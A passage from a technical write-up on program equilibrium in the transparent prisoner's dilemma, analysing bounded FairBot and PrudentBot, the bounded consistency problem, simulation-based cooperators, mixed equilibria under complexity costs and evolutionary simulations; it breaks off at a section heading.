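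Designers don't have to agree on k. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* also covers separately written programs with different limits, m and n. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and must extend its limit by an amount that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if m and n are both above a common threshold.

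Running time is a separate problem, because a program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the search order doesn't affect the theorem. If both copies try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a FairBot with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer.

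The limit also makes FairBot exploit some programs that would have cooperated with it. If an opponent's code is so complex that the shortest proof of its cooperation exceeds k characters, FairBot(k) defects and earns 3. Critch and colleagues consider this one of FairBot's advantages, because it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for every k, FairBot(k) also exploits the variant that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. In their proof system, swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite moves. Since FairBot(k) never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

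### Why PrudentBot's second check is expensive

The PrudentBot(k) that Duclaux and colleagues study cooperates if it finds proofs within its limit both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. To cooperate with FairBot(k), PrudentBot(k) therefore has to prove that this search fails.

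If proof searches are unlimited, PA cannot prove that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, which is why the original PrudentBot needs PA+1. If searches are limited to proofs of at most k characters, PA can prove that the search fails by listing every string up to that length and confirming that none is a proof that DefectBot cooperates. But the length of that list is exponential in k, and PrudentBot(k) needs a proof of the failed search that is no longer than k characters.

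Some failed searches can't be certified as failures by a proof within the search's own length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a k-character proof that it defects against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so the search must fail and the program defects. If a k-character proof in PA certified that failure, it would also prove that the program defects. The search would then have found that proof and succeeded, a contradiction.

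This example rules out a general method, but PrudentBot(k) needs a certificate only for particular searches. It cannot move to PA+1, because all programs in the bounded framework search for proofs in the same system, so only a larger search limit could help.

### The bounded consistency problem

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no PA proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction". PA proves Con(n) for each particular n, since this only requires checking finitely many strings. The bounded consistency problem is whether PA can prove Con(n) in about n characters.

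PrudentBot's certificate that PA has no k-character proof that DefectBot cooperates would yield, with a few more lines, a proof of Con(n) for some n just below k. If PA could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k characters, it could also prove in k characters that DefectBot cooperates, because a contradiction implies everything.

The known bounds leave the question open. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) reports that Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^δ characters for some δ > 0, and that Pavel Pudlák proved an upper bound polynomial in n. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes a linear upper bound for certain theories with finitely many axioms and an additional proof rule, but PA has infinitely many axioms. Even a linear bound might mean 10n characters, which is too long for a program with a limit of about n. Duclaux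 and colleagues know of no solution.

If PA has no proof of Con(n) in about n characters, PrudentBot(k) has no certificate either. If PA does have such a proof, PrudentBot(k) might still have no certificate, because the certificate could be slightly over the limit.

### What PrudentBot(k) does in either case

The table gives the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues report for large k, with PrudentBot(k)'s move first and the payoffs in brackets.

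| Opponent | If no certificate fits within k | If the certificates fit within k |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | D, C (3, 0) | D, C (3, 0) |
| **DefectBot** | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) |
| **FairBot(k)** | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) |
| **PrudentBot(k)** | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) |

CooperateBot fails the second check whatever the limit, so PrudentBot(k) exploits it in both cases. The right-hand column matches the unlimited PrudentBot.

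In the left-hand column, PrudentBot(k) defects against all fourteen opponents the paper lists, just as DefectBot does. A designer who replaced FairBot(k) with PrudentBot(k) would gain 1 point against each CooperateBot but lose 1 against each FairBot(k). Among these four opponents, the change would raise the total score only if CooperateBots were more common than FairBots.

Lean has verified that the programs cooperate if the certificate fits and defect if it does not. It has also verified that a certificate of this kind would give a short proof of consistency. It has not verified whether the certificate fits. Where Duclaux and colleagues need a single outcome for each pair of programs, they assume that no certificate fits. They call this a convention and repeat their analysis of equilibria and populations under the opposite assumption.

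Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues answer that it exists, since they have defined one. But PrudentBot was meant to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot, and nobody knows whether this version does both.

### Would a larger limit repair it?

If the first check keeps the limit k and the second gets a larger limit, a suitable polynomial in k, PrudentBot should probably be able to prove that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot. This is a conjecture, but the certificates are known to exist at a moderate length. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's polynomial bound as holding for a large class of natural theories.

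For mutual cooperation, FairBot(k) must also prove, within its own k characters, that PrudentBot will find the certificate. The certificate may be too long to write out in that space, so FairBot(k) would need a short general proof that such certificates exist for every k. PA may well supply one by proving Pudlák's theorem, but neither Critch and colleagues nor Duclaux and colleagues carry out the argument.

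The repair would also work only against opponents with comparable limits. By Friedman's lower bound, the certificates grow without bound as the opponent's search gets longer. So a PrudentBot with any fixed limit on its second check will defect against a FairBot whose own limit is large enough. Designers of such PrudentBots would have to roughly coordinate their limits, while designers of FairBots only have to set theirs above a threshold.

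Another possible repair keeps PA+1 for the second check and limits the length of its proofs. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it can prove that FairBot(k)'s search fails, using a number of characters that grows only with log k. This removes the known obstacle and stays closer to the original design, but this repair also still needs a full proof of cooperation.

### Simulation instead of proof

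The simulation-based version of FairBot, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, avoids proof searches altogether. Its name, ε-grounded FairBot, refers to the probability ε with which it cooperates immediately instead of copying its opponent's simulated move. With ε = 0.05, its average payoffs are:

| Opponent | ε-grounded FairBot earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 |
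| **DefectBot** | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| **Its own copy** | 2 | 2 |

The program cooperates with CooperateBot whether or not it runs a simulation. DefectBot exploits it in one game out of twenty, which lowers its average payoff by 0.05 compared with FairBot's. When it plays a copy of itself, each simulation starts another until one program in the chain cooperates immediately, and every program above that one then cooperates in turn. The chain contains 20 programs on average and ends with probability 1.

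With this game's payoffs, a pair of these programs is a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2, because switching to DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε and mutual cooperation earns 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the maximum ε is 2/3.

The same note proves that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and if FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates immediately. PA can therefore prove that if the ε-grounded program provably cooperates, then it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates. The proof assumes an unlimited search. Against FairBot(k), the ε-grounded program would have to run FairBot's entire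 proof search in 95% of games, so it would lose much of its speed advantage.

The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore defines a family of programs, PB_θ, whose second check requires only a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − ε, so the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PB_θ defects and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε. (The proposition as printed assigns the case θ = 1 − ε to defection, but its proof and the note's main theorem assign it to cooperation.) With ε = 0.05, PB_θ earns 2 if θ = 0.95 and 1.10 if θ = 1.

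The main theorem also covers CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. If θ is at most 1 − ε and ε is at most 2/3, any two programs from among FairBot, CIMCIC, PB_θ and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and are in equilibrium. Designers could therefore choose different methods and their programs would still cooperate, at least with unlimited proof searches.

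When proof searches are limited, PrudentBot may cooperate more easily with a simulator than with FairBot. To prove that a simulator usually defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot only has to prove that DefectBot defects and that the simulator copies it. This proof doesn't depend on any search failing, and Oesterheld notes that PA is enough for it.

Similarly, Duclaux and colleagues' EBot cooperates with PrudentBot(k) whether or not the certificates fit. EBot defects against every opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with any other opponent only if that opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that simulates its opponent and copies the move. Since EBot cooperates with PrudentBot(k), which defects against both DefectBot and CooperateBot, PrudentBot(k) must cooperate with MirrorBot. The same reasoning suggests that a bounded PB_θ with θ at most 1 −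 ε would cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot however the bounded consistency problem is resolved, although no published proof covers that pair.

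## Which designs are in equilibrium, with and without a cost of complexity

Without a penalty for complexity, a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium, although several other programs do just as well against FairBot. If each layer of reasoning lowers a player's payoff even slightly, that equilibrium disappears. Among the four main programs, mutual defection is then the only equilibrium without randomizing. Players can still cooperate in equilibrium if they randomize, choosing FairBot most of the time, CooperateBot occasionally, and PrudentBot half as often as CooperateBot. These calculations assume unlimited proof searches unless a limit is stated.

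### What other programs earn against FairBot

When complexity is free, FairBot, CooperateBot and PrudentBot all earn 2 against FairBot, so a pair of FairBots is only a weak equilibrium. These ties can break if the opponent might not be FairBot. If the opponent is DefectBot with a small probability δ, FairBot and PrudentBot earn 2 − δ on average, while CooperateBot earns 2 − 2δ, because it gets 0 from DefectBot where the others get 1. A few defectors are therefore enough to make FairBot better than CooperateBot. If the unexpected opponent is CooperateBot instead, FairBot and CooperateBot both earn 2 and PrudentBot earns 2 + δ. While complexity is free, FairBot does not earn more than PrudentBot against any of the four designs.

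### How many CooperateBots a population of FairBots can carry

Because CooperateBot ties with FairBot, CooperateBots could accumulate in a population of FairBots without changing any program's payoff. Suppose a share c of the population are CooperateBots, the rest are FairBots, and each program meets opponents at random. Every program then cooperates and earns R.

A DefectBot that joins this population earns T from each CooperateBot and P from each FairBot. Its average payoff is

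> cT + (1 − c)P = P + c(T − P),

which is more than R when

> c > (R − P)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. If 40% of the population are CooperateBots, DefectBot earns 1.8 and would do better as a FairBot. If 60% are, it earns 2.2, more than everyone else.

Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which raise the threshold to 2/3. Mutual defection is worth less in their version, so a DefectBot needs more opponents it can exploit to make up for its matches against FairBots. The payoff S does not affect the threshold, since no program receives it until a defector arrives.

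The same threshold appears in their list of all equilibria among eight programs with limited proof searches. The eight include CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot(k) but not PrudentBot(k). In one equilibrium, both players choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBot(k) with probability 1/3. Two-thirds is the largest share of CooperateBots that FairBots alone can protect.

The list also shows that programs other than FairBot can help keep DefectBots out. TitForTatBot makes the same move against each program in the set as that program makes against CooperateBot, so it defects against DefectBot. But OBot, another of the eight, exploits it. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everything else, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot while OBot defects.

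For this population to be in equilibrium, at least 1/9 of it must be FairBots. Let c and t be the shares of CooperateBots and TitForTatBots, with FairBots making up the rest. Everyone in the population earns 2. DefectBot would earn 3c, so c can be at most 2/3. OBot would earn 2c + 3t, which must also be at most 2. The share of FairBots is smallest when c is 2/3 and t is 2/9, which leaves 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues find that both players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium of this game, and that no other program appears in all of them.

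Transparency makes full cooperation possible, but the eight programs also have equilibria with less cooperation. In one, players choose CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players cooperate in 11 matches out of 18, and each earns 1.5 on average instead of 2. In another group of equilibria, both players always defect.

### PrudentBot needs no threshold

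PrudentBot can profit from a much smaller share of CooperateBots than DefectBot can. It earns T − R more than FairBot from each CooperateBot, so in the same population its average advantage over FairBot is c(T − R), which is positive whenever the share c of CooperateBots is above zero. If one program in ten is a CooperateBot, PrudentBot earns 2.1, FairBot earns 2 and DefectBot earns 1.2.

If the population contains a share p of PrudentBots and no DefectBots, CooperateBot earns 2(1 − p), while FairBot still earns 2. So when complexity has no cost, even a few PrudentBots break the tie with FairBot that allowed CooperateBots to accumulate. Any mix of FairBot and PrudentBot is an equilibrium, because the two always cooperate with each other.

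With limited searches, this argument holds only if PrudentBot(k)'s certificates fit within its limit. Otherwise, PrudentBot(k) earns no more than DefectBot and faces the same threshold.

### A price for each layer of reasoning

Looking for proofs takes effort, but the payoffs so far have not included it. Suppose instead that each program loses ε points per match for every level of modal depth, as a complexity cost. (This ε is unrelated to the probability ε in the ε-grounded FairBot.) CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0, so they have no penalty. FairBot loses ε and PrudentBot loses 2ε, whoever the opponent is.

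The table gives the row program's payoff after this cost. Bold marks the best reply to each opponent, assuming ε is below 1.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | **3** | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 − ε | 1 − ε | 2 − ε | **2 − ε** |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 − 2ε | 1 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε |

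A player who expects PrudentBot should submit FairBot, which gets the same cooperation with a smaller complexity penalty. Against FairBot, CooperateBot gets that cooperation with no penalty. Against CooperateBot, DefectBot earns 3, also with no penalty, and the best reply to DefectBot is DefectBot. However small ε is, each switch gives the other player a reason to switch, until both players defect.

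DefectBot is the only one of the four that is a best reply to itself, and no two different programs are best replies to each other. Mutual defection is therefore the only pure equilibrium, the only one in which neither player randomises.

The same is conjectured to hold among all modal agents. This would follow if every agent that cooperates with another agent of its own depth also cooperated with some agent one level shallower, because a player in a cooperative pair could then always save ε by switching to the shallower agent.

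The two-system agent, which cooperates if PA+1 can prove that its opponent cooperates and PA cannot, is a useful test because the obvious simpler replies fail to win its cooperation. It defects against CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. But it cooperates with an agent of depth 1 whose formula is ¬□⊥. That agent cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent, and PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, but PA cannot. Against the two-system agent, the depth-1 agent earns 2 − ε, while a copy of the two-system agent earns 2 − 2ε. The conjecture's prediction therefore holds here too, though one example does not prove the conjecture.

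### Equilibria in which players mix programs

Cooperation can survive the cost if players randomise. Let d, c, f and p be the probabilities that the opponent submits DefectBot, CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. They add up to 1, and they can also describe the shares of each program in a large population. The average payoffs are:

| Program | Average payoff after cost |
|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 1 + 2c |
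| **CooperateBot** | 2c + 2f |
| **FairBot** | 2 − d − ε |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 − d + c − 2ε |

DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from everyone else. CooperateBot earns 2 from its own copies and from FairBots, and 0 from DefectBots and PrudentBots. FairBot earns 1 from DefectBots and 2 from everyone else. PrudentBot's average is FairBot's plus the extra c it gets from CooperateBots, minus an extra ε deducted for its complexity.

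Subtracting one line from another gives three simple comparisons:

- PrudentBot does better than FairBot if c > ε.
- FairBot does better than CooperateBot if d + 2p > ε.
- CooperateBot does better than DefectBot if f > 1/2.

Barasz and colleagues object that FairBot wastes utility by cooperating with CooperateBots. It loses c points in each such match, so recovering those points is worthwhile only if CooperateBots make up more than a fraction ε of opponents.

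A mixture is an equilibrium if every program in it earns the same amount and no other program earns more. If ε is below 1/4 and both players use the same mixture, exactly three mixtures of the four programs are equilibria.

In mixtures without CooperateBots, PrudentBot always does worse than FairBot, so only DefectBot and FairBot remain. Everyone submitting DefectBot is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1. A mixture of DefectBot and FairBot with f = ε and d = 1 − ε is also an equilibrium. It has the same payoff, because the FairBots gain just enough from meeting each other to make up for what they lose by searching. A population of FairBots alone is not an equilibrium, because CooperateBot would get a higher payoff.

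Now suppose the mixture contains CooperateBots. FairBots must make up at least half of the mixture, or CooperateBot would do worse than DefectBot. PrudentBot then earns at least 1/2 − 2ε more than DefectBot, which is above zero, so the mixture can't include DefectBots. It must include PrudentBots, because otherwise CooperateBot would earn ε more than FairBot and replace it. The mixture must therefore consist of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot.

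For PrudentBot and FairBot to earn the same, c must equal ε. For FairBot and CooperateBot to earn the same with no DefectBots present, 2p must equal ε. The shares are therefore

> CooperateBot: ε  PrudentBot: ε/2  FairBot: 1 − 3ε/2

and everyone earns 2 − ε.

DefectBot would earn 1 + 2ε in this population, which is less than 2 − ε as long as ε is below 1/3. This is the condition for the mixture to be an equilibrium in which DefectBots would do worse.

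### The cooperative equilibrium with a cost of 0.1

If each level of depth costs a tenth of a point, the cooperative equilibrium looks like this:

| Program | Share | Average from matches | Complexity cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| **FairBot** | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0.05 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

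Both players cooperate in every match except those between a CooperateBot and a PrudentBot. Those matches make up 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01 of the total, so both players cooperate in 99% of matches.

The average payoff is 0.1 lower than it would be if complexity were free and everyone cooperated. Complexity costs account for 0.095 of this difference. The other 0.005 comes from exploitation, because a match between a CooperateBot and a PrudentBot yields 3 points in total instead of 4. As ε gets smaller, the share of FairBots approaches 1 and the average payoff approaches 2.

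Players could not do better by switching from these four to any other modal agent, however complex. CooperateBot and DefectBot are the only agents of depth 0. To earn more than FairBot, an agent of depth 1 would have to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot, and no agent of that depth can do both. An agent of depth 2 or more can, but PrudentBot already makes the best possible move against each of the three programs in the mixture and has the smallest complexity penalty possible at its depth.

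### Why this equilibrium needs some exploitation

FairBots make defection unprofitable, and CooperateBots benefit from this without bearing the cost of FairBot's added complexity. If nothing punished CooperateBots for this, they would replace the FairBots, and DefectBots would then exploit them.

PrudentBots punish CooperateBots by defecting against them. A CooperateBot saves 0.1 points per match by not searching for proofs, but it loses 2 points in the 5% of its matches where it meets a PrudentBot. That loss also averages 0.1 points per match, so it cancels the saving.

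But FairBots benefit from PrudentBots in turn, because PrudentBots keep CooperateBots rare and FairBots don't share the complexity cost of doing so. The population doesn't need programs that punish FairBots for this, or an endless series of others to enforce that punishment, because PrudentBots can recover their extra complexity cost by exploiting CooperateBots. PrudentBot's complexity cost is 0.1 points higher than FairBot's, and it gains 1 extra point in the 10% of its matches where it meets a CooperateBot, which averages 0.1 points per match.

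DefectBots would also gain from CooperateBots, but they would need CooperateBots to make up 45% of their opponents to match the population's payoff of 1.9. In this equilibrium, PrudentBots keep CooperateBots at 10%.

At equilibrium, PrudentBot's extra complexity cost over FairBot determines the share of CooperateBots, because PrudentBots must exploit enough CooperateBots to offset that cost. FairBot's complexity cost determines the share of PrudentBots, because CooperateBots must lose as much to PrudentBots as they save by not being FairBots. Lowering PrudentBot's cost would therefore reduce the share of CooperateBots and leave the share of PrudentBots unchanged. No player gains by switching designs at these shares, though simulated populations tend to circle around them rather than settle there.

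### Higher costs

At higher prices for depth, more equilibria appear. If ε is between 1/4 and 1/3, all four programs can coexist in these shares:

> DefectBot: 1 − 3ε  CooperateBot: ε  FairBot: 1/2  PrudentBot: 2ε − 1/2

Everyone earns 1 + 2ε, which is less than in the cooperative equilibrium. In the same range, a mixture without PrudentBots is also an equilibrium:

> DefectBot: ε  CooperateBot: 1/2 − ε  FairBot: 1/2

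Here everyone earns 2 − 2ε. PrudentBots remain absent because exploiting so few CooperateBots would not offset their extra complexity cost. With ε = 0.3, the three mixtures compare as follows.

| Mixture | DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without DefectBots** | 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| **All four programs** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
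| **Without PrudentBots** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.4 |

The two equilibria in which everyone earns 1 also remain. When ε exceeds 1/3, the first two mixtures in the table stop being equilibria, because DefectBot would earn more than the programs in the first and the second would need a negative share of DefectBots. The mixture without PrudentBots remains an equilibrium until ε reaches 1/2, so some cooperation is still possible above 1/3, where the best equilibrium no longer exists.

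The mixture without PrudentBots also matters at low costs if proof searches are limited. When no certificate fits within its limit, PrudentBot(k) makes the same moves as DefectBot but is penalized for its depth, so nobody would submit it, and the cooperative equilibrium described above disappears. The other three programs can still be in equilibrium at any ε below 1/2, with a small share of DefectBots exploiting CooperateBots in place of PrudentBots.

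With ε = 0.1, this population would consist of 10% DefectBots, 40% CooperateBots and 50% FairBots. Everyone would earn 1.8, compared with 1.9 in the equilibrium with PrudentBots. Both players would cooperate in 81% of matches instead of 99%. If bounded PrudentBots turned out not to work, cooperation would therefore fall a lot but not disappear.

### Costs that do not follow modal depth

Modal depth is a convenient measure because no agent of depth 1 can do what PrudentBot does. Real programs might instead pay for their length or for the time they spend searching. The equilibrium doesn't require each level of depth to cost the same. Suppose FairBot costs a per match and PrudentBot costs b, with b greater than a. The shares become

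> CooperateBot: b − a  PrudentBot: a/2  FairBot: 1 − b + a/2

and everyone earns 2 − a. DefectBot stays out if 2b − a is at most 1.

If FairBot and PrudentBot contain the same long theorem prover, their lengths are nearly equal. With complexity costs of a = 0.10 for FairBot and b = 0.11 for PrudentBot, only 1% of the population would be CooperateBots, and 94% would be FairBots. If PrudentBot's complexity cost is much higher than FairBot's, the mix is no longer an equilibrium. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, half the population would have to be CooperateBots for PrudentBot to earn as much as FairBot, and DefectBot would earn 2 in such a population while the other programs earned 1.9.

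Penalizing length creates a larger problem, because it brings in short programs that are not modal agents. One such program checks whether the opponent's code is exactly that of CooperateBot or DefectBot, defects if it is, and cooperates otherwise. FairBot and PrudentBot can each prove that this program will cooperate with them, and PrudentBot can also prove that it defects against DefectBot. The program therefore achieves mutual cooperation with both and exploits CooperateBot, without containing a theorem prover.

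In the population with ε = 0.1, the text-comparing program would earn 2.1 minus the cost of its few lines. If that cost is less than 0.2, the program does better than everyone else, so the mixture is no longer an equilibrium, even though it holds against every modal agent. The program is easy to exploit, since a DefectBot with one added comment would get past its check. But nobody in this population submits a disguised DefectBot, so this weakness doesn't reduce the program's payoff.

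A penalty on search time has a different effect because it depends on the opponent. A search can stop early if it finds a proof, but otherwise it must go through every proof up to its limit. PrudentBot therefore incurs its largest penalty against CooperateBot, where it searches for a proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot and finds none.

Suppose every successful search lowers a program's payoff by 0.02 and every failed one lowers it by 0.5. FairBot then loses 0.02 in each match of the cooperative mixture. PrudentBot loses 0.04 against FairBot and its own copies, and 0.52 against CooperateBot. The mixture is in equilibrium with about 4% CooperateBots, 1% PrudentBots and 95% FairBots, and everyone earns 1.98. If a failed search instead lowers the payoff by about 1, it cancels the extra point that PrudentBot gains from CooperateBot. PrudentBots then disappear, and this equilibrium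 no longer exists.

### A cost, a tie-breaker or a way to coordinate

In all of these models, complexity reduces a player's payoff in every match. This reduction makes CooperateBot a better reply to FairBot than another FairBot. But a preference for simplicity can also work without reducing payoffs.

A designer might maximize expected payoff and use simplicity only to break ties. If the designer were certain that the opponent was a FairBot, this rule would select CooperateBot, and the same chain of replies would begin. But if there is any chance of meeting a DefectBot, FairBot earns more than CooperateBot, so they don't tie and the chain doesn't start. PrudentBot still ties with FairBot if the designer expects no CooperateBots, but the designer would choose FairBot because it is simpler.

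A running cost also loses its effect if there are enough defectors. Suppose that 5% of opponents will always be DefectBots, whatever anyone else does, and that ε is 0.01. If everyone else submits FairBot, the four programs earn these amounts:

| Program | Net payoff |
|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 1.94 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1.93 |
| **CooperateBot** | 1.90 |
| **DefectBot** | 1.00 |

If the share of permanent defectors exceeds ε, FairBot is now the single best choice, and it keeps CooperateBots away without PrudentBots. The chain from FairBot to CooperateBot to DefectBot therefore starts only where defectors are rare compared with the cost of guarding against them.

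Simplicity can also help designers coordinate by making FairBot a focal point. The uniqueness result in *Is there only one FairBot?* supports that choice. In this case complexity does not reduce anyone's payoff, so a designer who switches from FairBot to CooperateBot gains nothing, and the chain of switches does not begin. The equilibrium is still weak, and a designer who expects some opponents to be CooperateBots has a reason to submit PrudentBot instead.

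Which of these roles simplicity plays depends partly on when the cost of complexity arises. A search for proofs uses computing time in every match, whereas designers write a program only once. If FairBot takes effort worth 10 points to write and then plays 10,000 matches, that effort comes to 0.001 points per match. With no other costs, FairBot would be a better choice than CooperateBot whenever more than one opponent in a thousand was a DefectBot. If PrudentBot took twice as much effort to write, it would be a better choice than FairBot whenever more than one opponent in a thousand was a CooperateBot.

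## What simulated populations of programs evolve towards

No player gains by leaving an equilibrium, but a population of programs may never reach one, and chance or mutation may move it away from one it has reached. Simulations so far have mostly ended in cooperation, with FairBot among the survivors. According to one argument, random mutation will eventually lead the same populations into mutual defection. The simulations and the argument make different assumptions about mutation, penalties for complexity, population size and the available programs.

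### Selection and chance

The simulations use replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a program's share of the population grows when its payoff beats the average. If program i has share xᵢ and average payoff uᵢ, and ū is the average payoff of the whole population, then

> dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

In a population of half FairBots and half DefectBots, FairBots earn 1.5 and DefectBots earn 1, so the average is 1.25. The FairBots' share therefore starts growing at 25% per unit of time, and the DefectBots' share starts shrinking at the same rate.

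The model has an infinite population and no mutation, so a program that is absent at the start never appears, and the ratio between two programs that earn the same payoff never changes. In a finite population, the shares of equally successful programs change at random, which biologists call neutral drift. In a population of one CooperateBot and N − 1 FairBots, the CooperateBot's descendants eventually replace all the FairBots with probability 1/N, and otherwise die out.

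### Cycles when complexity has a small cost

An informal simulation applied replicator dynamics to DefectBot, CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, with a small penalty ε for each level of modal depth. From almost every starting mixture, the shares followed a large cycle and never settled. Almost all the programs were FairBots most of the time. CooperateBots slowly became more common because they avoid FairBot's penalty. PrudentBots then multiplied by exploiting them, and once the CooperateBots were gone, FairBots replaced the PrudentBots because their penalty is smaller. DefectBots remained very rare throughout.

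The simulation's author did not publish the code, and reported without proof that the cooperative mixture from the previous section is unstable. A short calculation confirms the instability. Let c, f and p be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, and suppose that DefectBots are negligible. Then

> the ratio c/f grows at the rate ε − 2p, and the ratio p/f grows at the rate c − ε.

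These equations resemble predator-prey equations, with CooperateBots as the prey. The equilibrium is at c = ε and p = ε/2. Near that point, the shares spiral outward from it, and their distance from it grows at the rate ε²/4. With ε = 0.1, each circuit ends about 19% further out than it began. With ε = 0.01, it ends 1.6% further out, which fits the "very slow spiraling outward" that the author observed.

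The cycle eventually becomes so wide that the population is nearly uniform at each stage. By the same equations, the population is then almost all FairBot about 80% of the time if ε is 0.1, and about 98% of the time if ε is 0.01.

Such wide cycles can drive a program extinct in a finite population. While CooperateBots and PrudentBots are both rare, one share grows by about the same factor as the other shrinks. If CooperateBots fall to one in a million before they recover, PrudentBots will be roughly that rare by the time CooperateBots are common again. A population of ten thousand would probably have lost one of them by then. If it lost the PrudentBots, nothing would stop CooperateBots from spreading until DefectBots could exploit them.

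Under replicator dynamics without PrudentBots, DefectBots eventually take over even in an infinite population. With ε = 0.1, any small deviation from the equilibrium of DefectBots, CooperateBots and FairBots more than doubles each time the population cycles around it. Once DefectBots have taken over, FairBots can return only if something raises their share above ε, because below that level they meet each other too rarely to make up the payoff they lose by searching.

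The same author tried a second model, in which programs enter one at a time and never leave. Each entrant is the modal agent that earns the most against the current population. The entrants were always CooperateBots, FairBots or PrudentBots, unless FairBots and PrudentBots were very scarce at the start.

Suppose, for example, that ε is 0.1 and the population starts with 100 FairBots. The first 25 entrants are CooperateBots, which brings their share to 20%. PrudentBot is now the best reply, and 125 of them enter, reducing the CooperateBots' share to 10%. The next 2,250 entrants are FairBots. DefectBot is never the best reply, because it would need a much larger share of CooperateBots than the population ever reaches. Later swings are smaller, with CooperateBots moving between about 5% and 11% of the population. Programs cannot be removed by chance in this model, so it cannot show what would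 happen after PrudentBots died out.

### Eight programs with free complexity

Duclaux and colleagues simulated a different set of programs, with limited proof searches, no penalty for complexity, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Their main library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot(k), TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, the variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects, and DBot, which does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot.

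They first computed every equilibrium of this library. There are infinitely many, but all of them are mixtures of 21 "extreme" ones, which form three separate groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Matches with mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 16 | 100% | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 1 | 61% | 1.5 |
| **Full defection** | 4 | 0% | 0 |

To find out which group a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every combination of shares equally likely. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, FairBot(k) and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of them. Only FairBot(k) and TitForTatBot survived in 30, only FairBot(k) and CooperateBot in 7, and only FairBot(k) in 8. FairBot(k)'s final share was always at least 15%, above the minimum of 1/9 (about 11%) in a fully cooperative equilibrium.

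The choice of opponents gives FairBot(k) a strong start. If all eight programs have equal shares, their average payoffs are:

| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **FairBot(k)** | 1.88 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 1.63 |
| **OBot** | 1.38 |
| **CooperateBot, EBot and the FairBot variant** | 0.88 each |
| **DefectBot** | 0.75 |
| **DBot** | 0 |

FairBot(k) leads partly because it exploits DBot, EBot and its own variant, earning 3 from each by defecting while they cooperate.

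CooperateBots survive because selection against them stops once the programs that exploit them are gone. CooperateBots, FairBots and TitForTatBots then all get a payoff of 2, so their shares stay constant under replicator dynamics. A run that ends in full cooperation therefore doesn't show that the final mixture would withstand years of drift or the arrival of a new program.

### What PrudentBot would have changed

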